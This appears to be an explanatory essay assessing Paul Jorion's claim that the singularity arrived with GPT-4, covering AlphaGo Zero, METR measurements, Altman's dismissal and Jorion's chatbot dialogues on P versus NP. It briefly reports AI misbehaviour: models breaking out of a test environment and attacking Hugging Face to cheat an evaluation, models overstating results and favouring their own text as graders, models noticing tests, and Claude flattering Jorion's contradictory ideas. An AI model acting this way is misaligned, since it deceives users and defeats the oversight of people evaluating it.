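# Paul Jorion's claim that the singularity began with GPT-4

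## What does Jorion mean by saying the singularity has happened?

Paul Jorion is a Belgian anthropologist who wrote artificial intelligence software in the late 1980s and has since written mostly about economics and technology. He holds that the technological singularity took place on 14 March 2023, the day the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, the model behind a new version of its chatbot ChatGPT. The singularity is the supposed point after which machine intelligence exceeds ours and technology develops beyond human control. People who expect it usually place it years or decades in the future. Jorion makes his claim in a short book of March 2024, *L'avènement de la Singularité* (The Advent of the Singularity), and in related interviews, including *With AI, we have invented a machine that is more intelligent*, with the journalist Samuel Ribot (2024).

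Jorion came to AI indirectly, as they told the Belgian business daily L'Écho in *With AI, we have created something that is more intelligent* (2024). In 1987 they joined a Paris laboratory that applied computing to the human sciences, and went to an AI conference in Bordeaux. An Englishman there offered them a job at British Telecom, which was setting up an AI team. At British Telecom, Jorion wrote a program called ANELLA, short for Associative Network with Emergent Logical and Learning Abilities. The military funded the work until 1990, when the money stopped with the Cold War over.

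Three decades later, some young researchers in Milan told Jorion that the old work had been revolutionary. Their joint bid for European funding failed, but a French businessman who read Jorion's blog offered to help. In June 2022 he and Jorion founded Pribor, a three-person company that rebuilt ANELLA with modern tools. Jorion told L'Écho that Pribor wants to base its machines on a real understanding of how the human mind works, while other developers rely on statistics about which word tends to come next. ChatGPT, which relies on such statistics, came out five months after Pribor was founded. Jorion was therefore praising a competitor when he declared GPT-4 more intelligent than people, which makes his judgement a little more credible.

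### What OpenAI released that day

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write and reason in words. Software first splits the text into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. The network then computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "the capital of Belgium is", a good model gives "Brussels" most of the probability. During training, a computer compares each prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another, to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

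GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion parameters, and Le Temps (2023) put its training text at 167 times the size of English Wikipedia. Nobody entered grammar rules or facts by hand. In the magazine Nota (2023), the computer scientist François Fleuret compared this kind of learning to having billions of monkeys write programs at random and keeping the one that passes the tests. The comparison is a caricature, since training moves the parameters in a calculated direction, but Fleuret's point was that we can know how such a program was made and still not understand how it works. Fleuret added that five or ten years earlier, researchers thought results like ChatGPT's would need a much more complex approach.

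OpenAI then tuned the model on answers that people had rated, and put it online as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March. According to OpenAI's technical report, it scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. The report did not disclose the model's size or training method. Within two weeks, a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published a paper that found "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4, meaning ability across roughly the whole range of human intellectual tasks. Jorion was not alone in being struck by the model, but the Microsoft paper was about how much GPT-4 could do, and a singularity requires more than broad ability.

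### A theory of thought made of words

Jorion's earlier work gave a reason to take a word-predicting machine seriously. In *Principes des systèmes intelligents* (1989, though some listings give 1990), Jorion asked whether thought might result from a universe of words organising itself, which would be a short cut to artificial intelligence. The method, set out in *Outline of Principes des systèmes intelligents* (Jorion, 1990), is to imitate thought with words only and then see whether anything is missing.

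In this theory, memory is a network that stores links between pairs of words. "Apple" as a link between Adam and Eve is a different piece of information from "apple" as a link between pear and plum, and a word's meaning is the set of links it belongs to. On Jorion's account, people reason by improvising, which they have learned to do, and correcting themselves as they go, rather than by following rules. Logicians later abstracted the rules from this habit. Affect sets the network moving. Emotional values give it slopes and pits, a worry is a pit that thoughts keep falling into, and saying the words brings some relief for a while. A machine has no affect, but a programmer can make it mimic affect.

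Someone who believed this in 1989 would not find it absurd, in 2023, that a system trained only on text could reason. But GPT-4 fits the theory only partly. A language model has no built-in counterpart to affect, the driving force in Jorion's theory, and it learns by brute force, which the outline lists as a "temptation" under the heading of the chimpanzee on the typewriter. GPT-4 supported the half of the theory that says words may be enough, but not the half about affect, on which Jorion had founded a company.

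The outline also includes the line "A computer is not intelligent, intelligence is assigned to a computer by its user". Similarly, Jorion (1990), in *Summary in English of PRINCIPES DES SYSTEMES INTELLIGENTS*, proposed to leave out the question of whether there is a "subject" inside the machine, since we never ask for proof of one in the people we talk to. If users assign intelligence, it makes some sense to date a superior intelligence from the day the public could talk to it. Otherwise, 14 March is an odd choice, because the model already existed. Jorion told Ribot that the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose had a disconcerting conversation with an unrestricted version of GPT-4 in February 2023, weeks before the supposed singularity.

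### The older idea, and Jorion's four versions of it

The reasoning behind the singularity goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention we would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

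Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Vinge meant a point past which our models of the future stop working because something more intelligent than us is shaping it. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The extracts in *Comment s'imaginait-on la Singularité il y a trente ans ?* (Jorion 2023), posted in French on 16 December 2023, open with that sentence. GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 falls well inside the window, but this is weak support for Jorion's claim because the window is 25 years wide. Vinge was also forecasting greater-than-human intelligence, so GPT-4 meets the forecast only if it was more intelligent than humans.

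Critics are suspicious of the whole tradition. *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025) compares its believers to pseudoscientists, who use scientific language to make promises about the future seem true. Jorion's version can at least be tested now, because he says the singularity has already happened, while the test of a forecast can always be put off. But testing it requires knowing what he means by the singularity, and he has given four answers. Two come from the interviews already mentioned. The third is from *The Prince and the Honest Man Facing the Singularity* (Jorion, 2024), an essay for the French online magazine *AOC*. The last is from a video of 4 May 2024, whose transcript Jorion reposted the following January in *La Singularité* (Jorion, 2025).

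| What the singularity is | Source | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of technology, because something more intelligent exists and can take decisions | Ribot, 30 March 2024 | People try to stop or steer the technology, and fail |
| AI advances exponentially and quickly passes human intelligence, because it can program itself | L'Écho, 5 March 2024 | AI systems build better AI systems with little human help |
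| AI improves by chain reaction, on challenges it sets itself, and solves age-old puzzles, which brings an explosion of new technologies | Jorion, 5 March 2024 | Old problems fall, and new technologies follow from the answers |
| AIs talk to one another and drive events, and human views are less and less required | Jorion, 4 May 2024 | Work goes on as well, or better, without human judgement |

Le Vif's review of the book (2024) quotes a fifth wording, close to the first, in which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible and changes civilisation in ways nobody can predict.

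In Good's story these happen more or less together, but one can happen without another. Vinge argued, in a passage Jorion translated, that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. If that is right, we could lose control of a technology that human engineers still build by hand, because any government or company that stopped would fall behind. An AI could also program its successors while people stayed in control, which is what Good hoped for.

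A system can also solve old puzzles without starting a chain reaction of self-improvement. Jorion's own example in L'Écho is AlphaFold, a system from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that predicts how proteins fold, a task that had looked enormous. Human researchers designed AlphaFold for that one job, and it did not go on to design a better AlphaFold. Human views have also been less necessary for years in trading, where programs exchange orders with one another faster than any person could follow, but nobody considers these programs superior minds.

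The second version also has a mathematical difficulty. An exponentially growing quantity grows in proportion to its present size, dx/dt = kx, so that x = x₀eᵏᵗ. It doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date, and no point on its curve differs in kind from any other. A real singularity requires faster growth. If the growth rate is proportional to the square of the size, dx/dt = kx², then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). Jorion describes exponential progress, which has no such moment. "Less and less required" doesn't identify one either, since it describes a gradual change.

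The other element in Jorion's wording, the claim that the machine overtook us, can be dated. It is a claim about how intelligent GPT-4 was, and the chain reaction, the self-programming and the loss of control are supposed to follow from it. Someone could accept that GPT-4 was cleverer than most people in March 2023 and still find that none of the four conditions in the table held at that time.

### From a levelling down to an advent

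Jorion was not an admirer of ChatGPT at first. On 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4, the Belgian magazine *Trends-Tendances* published Jorion's piece on whether ChatGPT's probabilistic approach was a levelling down (*un nivellement par le bas*), according to the title listed on Jorion's blog. One would expect that question from a founder of Pribor. The tone changed within weeks. On 13 April the blog described ChatGPT's impact as colossal, "physical and metaphysical", and a post soon afterwards dealt with the emergence of fluent speech and consciousness in large language models (emergence is the appearance of abilities that the designers did not build in). A video called *La Singularité* followed on 1 May and another, *Pourquoi la Singularité est une explosion*, on 8 May. The second title uses Good's image of an explosion, but neither title makes clear whether the explosion had already happened.

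In a comment below Xerfi Canal's *Comprendre la « Singularité »* (2025), a post about a filmed interview, Jorion recalls submitting the book's manuscript on 23 July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release. Two prestigious publishers in turn accepted it with enthusiasm and then refused it. Jorion thinks the theme frightened them, but says neither publisher put it that way. Jorion adds that the thesis was commonplace by 2025 but not when the book was written. That is only partly true, since the *New York Times* had run Streitfeld's (2023) article *Silicon Valley Confronts the Idea That the 'Singularity' Is Here* on 11 June 2023, six weeks before Jorion submitted the manuscript. Jorion's thesis was more distinctive for dating the singularity to an exact day than for suggesting that it might have arrived.

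Later in 2023, Paul Jorion's blog announced the book under its first title, *14 mars 2023 : le jour où le genre humain fut assailli par le doute* ("14 March 2023: the day when doubt assailed the human race"). This claim is more modest than the one in the published title and easier to defend, because it dates a shock to human self-esteem that many people did feel that spring. When Textuel published the book on 6 March 2024, the title announced the advent of the singularity, and the subtitle described humans as shaken.

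Jorion did not keep to a single date even that week. On 5 March *L'Écho* printed the interview in which he dates the singularity to the release of GPT-4. On the same day his essay in *AOC* offered a hypothesis about November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back four days later. Jorion suggests that OpenAI's leaders knew the singularity had arrived and that their real disagreement was over whether to tell the world. His evidence is mainly two remarks by Altman, one about having seen the frontier of discovery pushed back within "the last fortnight", the other about a moment of fear over whether OpenAI had made "a tool or a creature". But GPT-4 had been on public sale for eight months by then, so if Altman did let a secret slip, it must have concerned a later system. In that case, the singularity that worried the board did not arrive with GPT-4's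 release on 14 March.

Jorion made a video on 4 May 2024, two months after the book came out. Jorion's blog lists it in English as "Has the Singularity taken place yet?" In the video, Jorion first treats the singularity as a future event, describing what will change "when the Singularity takes place", and then as a past one, mentioning telltale signs "that this has happened". Jorion offers only one sign and calls it indirect. After working through hard problems by passing answers from one chatbot to another, Jorion spent a weekend putting off the next problem because the next version of GPT would make the effort a waste. Jorion took this to show that humans are "very much out of the race". It is a good observation about how quickly a person's work with these tools can lose its value, but Jorion was still waiting for OpenAI to finish and release that next version.

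## Has AI been improving itself since GPT-4?

When L'Écho asked whether the machine had now overtaken us for good, Jorion agreed and attributed this to AI's "ability to programme itself". GPT-4 could write computer code in March 2023, but writing code for a user falls far short of building a better GPT-4. Jorion gave L'Écho no example of GPT-4 doing that. His arguments are indirect, and the one that appears in both interviews about the book concerns a board game.

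### The Go match

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, at the board game Go. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor started with only the rules, practised against itself, and then beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0, as Jorion told both L'Écho and Ribot. Jorion concludes that progress is faster once humans are no longer involved.

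Jorion calls this successor AlphaZero, a later program that also played chess. The 100–0 result belongs to AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). The mix-up is harmless, but other results in the paper matter more.

AlphaGo Zero used a neural network that looks at the board and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. This search usually found better moves than the network did alone. After the game, a computer adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result. In symbols, training made this quantity as small as possible:

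(z − v)² − πᵀ log p

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, while p and π are the move probabilities from the network and the search. The full formula also has a term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better move probabilities to copy. After 36 hours of training, starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero passed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. The 100–0 match took place after 72 hours.

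This is a real case of a machine improving without human examples, and one of DeepMind's comparisons supports Jorion. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. The second network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day.

However, AlphaGo Zero differed from the old AlphaGo in its network design as well as its training data. DeepMind's engineers found that two of their design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. They also built AlphaGo Master, which combined the new design with human data.

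| Program | Used human games? | Design | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | Old | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | New | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (larger version, 40 days' training) | No | New | 5,185 |

AlphaGo gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points between the top and bottom rows while it was still using the human games. With that lead, AlphaGo Master would have won practically every game against the old AlphaGo too. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, which is impressive, but much less so than 100–0. Most of the improvement came from people designing a better program. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) summarises a related point by the psychologist Gary Marcus, that human knowledge had gone into the system and that it could not handle variations of the game without more training.

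AI research may also be unlike Go. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* describes Go as a tightly constrained game of perfect information, in which a computer can accurately simulate millions of games. Using the rules to determine who won each game takes almost no time or money. To test an idea for a better language model, a researcher has to train a model, which can take weeks and a lot of money. Even then, people may disagree about whether the new model is better.

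The Go argument also fits GPT-4 badly. GPT-4 learned from human writing and human ratings, so its training was closer to that of the AlphaGo version that lost. If learning without human examples is what counts, the decisive step came in 2017, with a program that could only play Go. Language models moved in this direction later. In January 2025, a reader commenting on Jorion's blog brought up DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that had learned ways of reasoning by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It is a much better example for Jorion than GPT-4, though it too started from a network trained on human text.

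### The snowball

Le Vif quotes a second argument from the book. Jorion wrote that GPT-5 would have absorbed all the conversations people had with GPT-4. Those people would have had more to contribute than before, because GPT-4 gave them a synthesis of billions of pieces of data that had been out of their reach. In this argument, a better model improves its users, and their conversations then improve the next model.

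The claim that all conversations were used for training was wrong from the start. Two weeks before GPT-4 came out, OpenAI stopped training by default on what customers sent through its API, and from April 2023 it let ChatGPT users opt out as well. OpenAI lists information from users among GPT-5's training data, so some conversations probably were included.

But a loop like this doesn't have to grow like a snowball. Suppose each new model's improvement is r times the previous one. If r is one half, the improvements add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the first. The total grows without limit only if r stays at 1 or above. Jorion's view of GPT-4 suggests that r should fall, because the more intelligent a model is than its users, the less they have to teach it. The snowball also depends on human contributions, while the Go argument was that progress speeds up without them. In March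 2024 GPT-5 was still well over a year away, so the snowball was a forecast and couldn't show that a chain reaction had begun the year before.

### Waiting for the next release

The third argument is based on the postponed weekend of work. In *Has the Singularity taken place yet?*, Jorion concluded from it that people were out of the race.

Suppose a job takes T days with today's tool, and a tool that is s times faster will arrive in w days. Someone who waits finishes after w + T/s days, so waiting is quicker whenever

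w < T(1 − 1/s).

If a job takes ten days and a new tool would do it twice as fast, waiting for the tool saves time as long as it arrives in less than five days. This is true of any tool, intelligent or not. In 1999 Chris Gottbrath and other astronomers at the University of Arizona did a similar calculation for ordinary computers. They found that if computers double in speed every 18 months, anyone facing a calculation of more than about 26 months will finish sooner by waiting and buying a faster machine later, but nobody took this to mean that astronomers could no longer compete.

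Jorion was also still choosing the problems, telling one chatbot to argue with itself, and carrying the answers to another. He was postponing this work until the new model came, not handing it over. If the chatbots had picked the next problem and spent the weekend on it without him, that would have been a sign of people dropping out of the race.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The fourth argument is the theory that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in a quarrel over whether to reveal the singularity. The board took him back after 745 of the company's 770 employees threatened to resign. In his *AOC* essay, Jorion explicitly reasons that such a quarrel is more likely to have happened if it explains events that are otherwise obscure.

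Besides Altman's two remarks about a discovery and a "creature", Jorion cites Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was on the board and helped to dismiss Altman. The month before, when asked whether a future GPT-5 might state a new mathematical conjecture within five years, Sutskever replied by asking whether the current model couldn't already do so. Jorion also cites a Reuters report that several researchers had written to the board about a major discovery.

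There is nothing wrong with this kind of reasoning, provided that one compares the explanation with its rivals. Let H be Jorion's hypothesis, R the rival hypothesis that the directors no longer trusted Altman, and E the events. Probability theory gives

P(H|E) / P(R|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|R)] × [P(H) / P(R)].

The events support Jorion's hypothesis only if they were more likely under it than under the rival explanation, that the board had stopped trusting Altman. Jorion doesn't make this comparison, although the essay quotes the board's complaint that Altman had not been consistently candid. A board that had stopped trusting its chief executive might also dismiss him suddenly and say little about why. The remaining consideration is how likely each explanation was before the events, and disputes between boards and chief executives are far more common than hidden singularities.

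Later statements by the participants favour the rival explanation. On 8 March 2024, three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI published the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but people who had voted against Altman gave similar reasons. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly withheld information. In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He was already considering it before GPT-4's release, so a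 discovery in November 2023 can't have been the original reason.

The discovery itself was apparently real. Press reports called it Q*, and in July 2024 Reuters reported that it had become a project code-named Strawberry. In September OpenAI released the result as o1, a language model trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. So if a machine excited or frightened OpenAI's leaders in November 2023, it was probably an early version of o1, not GPT-4. Jorion told Ribot that Q* might involve a quantum model and could break all existing encryption, but o1 had nothing to do with quantum computing and did not break the world's encryption. Something a little like his fear came up three years later. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that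 protects the internet, though US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

### How much AI research AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that covers the whole period since GPT-4. METR times how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Clark (2026) lists the results by year in *Import AI 455*.

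| Year | Model | Length of task | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 times |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 10 times |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours | 9 times |
| 2026 (to May) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 2 times |

On this measure, GPT-4's jump was large but slightly smaller than each of the next two, so March 2023 does not stand out from the fast overall trend. GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks half the time, so it is also hard to see how it could have built its own successor, a job that takes a large team many months.

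By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to the work.

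By a rough calculation, this is far from a chain reaction. If AI research consisted entirely of such tasks and agents did their 46% instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. In March the limit would have been 1.3. The true figure could be lower, because many research tasks take longer than four hours, or higher, because cheap agents let researchers try things they would otherwise have skipped. But as long as people have to do about half of the work, their speed limits how fast research can go.

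People may also be doing the harder half of the research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result for two unpublished papers. Agents had six days to answer each paper's main question. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both answers.

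One human method and two papers are limited evidence, and newer models may do better. Still, this evidence fits the pattern we would expect from the Go match, with agents doing well when a computer can score the result and much less well when someone has to judge which idea is worth trying.

The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they have not seen. METR calculated from this record in November 2026 that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. AI's help with research may be part of the reason, though more computing power and better human ideas could have the same effect. The faster decline began almost three years after GPT-4 was released.

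Other measures are less clear. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, tracked records on seven problems in algorithmic efficiency and found no clear acceleration in any of them, although mathematical discovery had sped up. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached".

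If the singularity requires AI to program itself without needing us, as Jorion told L'Écho, it had not happened even by the end of 2026. The year 2026 is a reasonable date if partial self-improvement is enough.

### Other people's dates

Over eighteen months, Altman placed the singularity first in the past, then in the present, and then in the near future. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that we were "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. In July 2026, he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In December 2026, according to Sanders, he said that we were "on the eve of the singularity".

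This is less of a problem for Altman than for Jorion, because Altman says the singularity happens bit by bit, along "one smooth curve". In 2025 he wrote that AI was helping people to build better AI, but that this was only a "larval version" of a system that rewrites its own code. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took the July remark to mean that AI could now improve itself. Yet in December Altman still described full self-improvement as a button that nobody had pushed, and called for limits on how fast and how far it could go. Altman, who runs OpenAI and dates the start of the singularity as early as 2025, therefore still thinks that the full self-improvement Jorion attributes to March 2023 lies ahead.

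The July remark came days after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also wrote that we were in the singularity. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity, an AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself as well as escape human control. But these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI shut them down. Tom's Hardware suggested a more measurable test. In an intelligence explosion, the capability gained from each unit of computing should rise rapidly, but OpenAI's figures showed the cost of a unit of capability going up.

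Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the whole discussion. In an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd one. He also criticizes Geoffrey Hinton, whose change of mind about AI Jorion often cites. According to Jordan, Hinton thinks we can reproduce the brain in silicon, copy it as often as we like, and get exponential growth by combining what the copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. That seems too sweeping, since companies already run thousands of copies of a single model. Exponential growth is the doubtful step, but OpenAI's falling loss makes even that harder to dismiss than it was in 2023.

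Jordan also suspects the companies of seeking attention and excuses before they sell shares to the public. Leroux and Larivée urge caution about the motives of the singularity's "messiahs". This worry is fair for Altman, whose company sells the technology, but less so for Jorion, whose own company was backing a different technology.

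## Do Jorion's examples and chatbot dialogues show understanding?

Jorion's other main argument is that the machines already think as we do, or better. He often does not separate the claims that a model reasons, that it understands, and that it is conscious. A model reasons if it can work out correct answers to new problems. It understands if it grasps what its words mean, though philosophers define understanding in different ways. It is conscious if being that model feels like something.

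L'Écho asked Jorion about an objection from Luc de Brabandere, a Belgian mathematician and business philosopher, who holds that a computer can simulate discomfort but cannot feel it, and that a machine will never come up with a good title for a novel. Jorion replied that this was all true until GPT-4 and told a story about a poem. A good poem may answer the claim about titles, but it isn't evidence that a computer can feel discomfort.

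### A poem, a pizza and two strange conversations

A reader of Jorion's blog had posted a poem by Jacques Prévert, a popular French poet, as something no machine could match. Jorion explained Prévert's technique to the chatbot and judged its third attempt better than the original. He was the only judge and knew which poem was which. Smart (2023), a Belgian cooperative for freelance workers, found that ChatGPT's poems in the styles of Verlaine, Prévert and the singer Thiéfaine had much the same structure and the same clichés.

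Other readers have shown a preference similar to Jorion's, though. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed non-expert readers real poems and imitations by GPT-3.5. The readers could not tell them apart and rated the imitations higher, perhaps because the imitations were easier to follow. Such results show that a model has skill with language and possibly some understanding of how a poet works.

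The pizza story is better evidence. Alex Albert, an engineer at the American company Anthropic, hid a sentence about pizza toppings in texts about programming, start-ups and finding work you love, then asked the company's Claude 3, a GPT-4-class model, for the best topping. Claude answered, and added that the sentence looked so out of place that it might be a joke or a test of its attention. Jorion told Ribot that Claude had discovered the sentence among hundreds of thousands of documents on computer science and mathematics, but the model could read only about 150,000 words at a time.

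Nobody had asked for that remark. Guessing why someone put a sentence where it doesn't belong takes reasoning and, in the everyday sense, understanding, though a program could do it without feeling anything. The remark was not a fluke. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use far more accurately than chance, though less accurately than people.

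The two other stories are meant as evidence about consciousness, but they are weaker evidence. Jorion described Kevin Roose's conversation of February 2023 as one with an unrestricted GPT-4, but Roose was talking to the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which ran on an early GPT-4 and had rules. He asked about those rules and invited it to describe its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the side of the personality that we hide. The chatbot later declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife (Jorion says girlfriend). Its training text contained plenty of fiction about machines with secret desires, and Roose's questions had invited it to play such a machine.

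Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person, and said that it had asked him for a lawyer. In the interview he published, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. The question assumed that LaMDA was sentient, which the interview was meant to test. Jorion calls Lemoine "whimsical" to explain why people ignored the story, not to cast doubt on it.

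### The philosophy exam

The French philosopher Raphaël Enthoven rejects the idea of machine consciousness and argues in *L'Esprit artificiel* (2024) that a machine will never be a philosopher. His main evidence is a contest on 14 June 2023, when he and ChatGPT both answered an exam question on whether happiness is a matter of reason. *Épreuve du bac de philo* (Pessis, 2023) announced the writer Éliette Abécassis as referee. Enthoven won easily. Jorion repeated the contest with GPT-4 in spring 2024, and chatbots marked the answers. L'Écho's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024) gives the marks out of 20.

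| Marking | Enthoven | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Original match, 2023 | 20 | 11 (ChatGPT) |
| Replay, marked by Claude 3 | 19 | 19 (GPT-4) |
| Replay, marked by ChatGPT | 13.6 | 17.6 (GPT-4) |

Only ChatGPT preferred the machine's essay, which ChatGPT itself had written. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models tend to favour their own text. The markers' scores for Enthoven also differed by up to 6.4 points, more than the 4 points between the two essays in ChatGPT's marking. GPT-4 may well have written a much better essay than its predecessor, but to know that we would need several human markers who weren't told who wrote what. Enthoven could reply that a good exam essay doesn't make anyone a philosopher, but then his own win doesn't prove much either.

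### Two Claudes discuss P versus NP

In April 2024 Jorion began using chatbots as research partners. Some years earlier, Yu Li, a lecturer at the Université de Picardie, had asked him for help with P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most about nᵏ steps, where n is the size of the input and k is a fixed number. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly.

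Suppose we have 100 whole numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to zero. There are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 selections to try, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but checking any one takes at most 99 additions. No one knows whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check can also be solved quickly, perhaps by a method we haven't found. Most experts think the answer is no.

Jorion asked Claude 3 to create a double of itself. The model then wrote both voices, Claude 1 and Claude 2, which discussed the problem while Jorion commented. He later described one of them as a devil's advocate, but in the prompt given in *P vs NP* (Jorion, 2024), he asked only for questions and answers.

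Jorion's opening idea was that solving and verifying may not be comparable, because solving a jigsaw takes eyes and hands, while verifying it takes only eyes. Claude 2 correctly answered that the theory assumes the same abstract machine for both tasks and counts its steps, which makes the hands irrelevant. But neither participant pursued the point.

The next day, in *P vs NP exposed?* (Jorion, 2024), Jorion suggested that the whole problem might be an "epistemic fallacy", because checking an answer may depend on the physical world in a way that finding it does not. Claude 2 called this a profound insight. Claude 1 then misstated the problem in a way that supported Jorion's suggestion, saying that P versus NP "assumes" that whatever we can verify quickly we can also solve quickly, and that this assumption might fail. A day earlier, Claude 2 had correctly described this as the open question,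 and Claude 1 had added that most people expect the answer to be no.

In *P vs NP*, on 8 April, Jorion asked why anyone who has solved a problem needs to verify the solution. They may not need to, but NP is defined in terms of checking a given solution, however it was found. Claude 1 called this question profound too, and said that the distinction between solving and verifying seemed to collapse. The previous day, both voices had praised Jorion for seeing that solving and verifying were fundamentally different.

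In *GPT-4, how to rethink the P vs NP conjecture* (2024), Jorion admits that Claude had agreed with everything and might be a "yes-man AI", and so gave the transcript to GPT-4 to examine critically. This was sensible, but Jorion asked GPT-4 how to rethink the conjecture in light of the debate, which presupposes that the debate had given a reason to rethink it. GPT-4 found "a profound shift in how we understand problem-solving". Jorion then showed this review to Claude, which called it fascinating.

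In *P vs NP*, Jorion (2024) called the result "the equivalent of a research program". It proposes to study the "experiential complexity" of solving problems, but it does not define that quantity and contains no theorem. The posts mention no check by a mathematician. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) distinguishes the formal conjecture from the looser idea that whatever is easy to check is easy to compute. Jorion's discussion hardly addressed the formal conjecture. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026.

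In *Rethinking problem solving*, Jorion (2024) defends the exercise against sceptics as a fruitful dialogue with a very powerful tool. Claude kept to the subject and explained the main philosophies of mathematics competently when Jorion asked. But it did not hold on to the correct answer from the first day, as someone who understood P versus NP would have.

### What a graph gains

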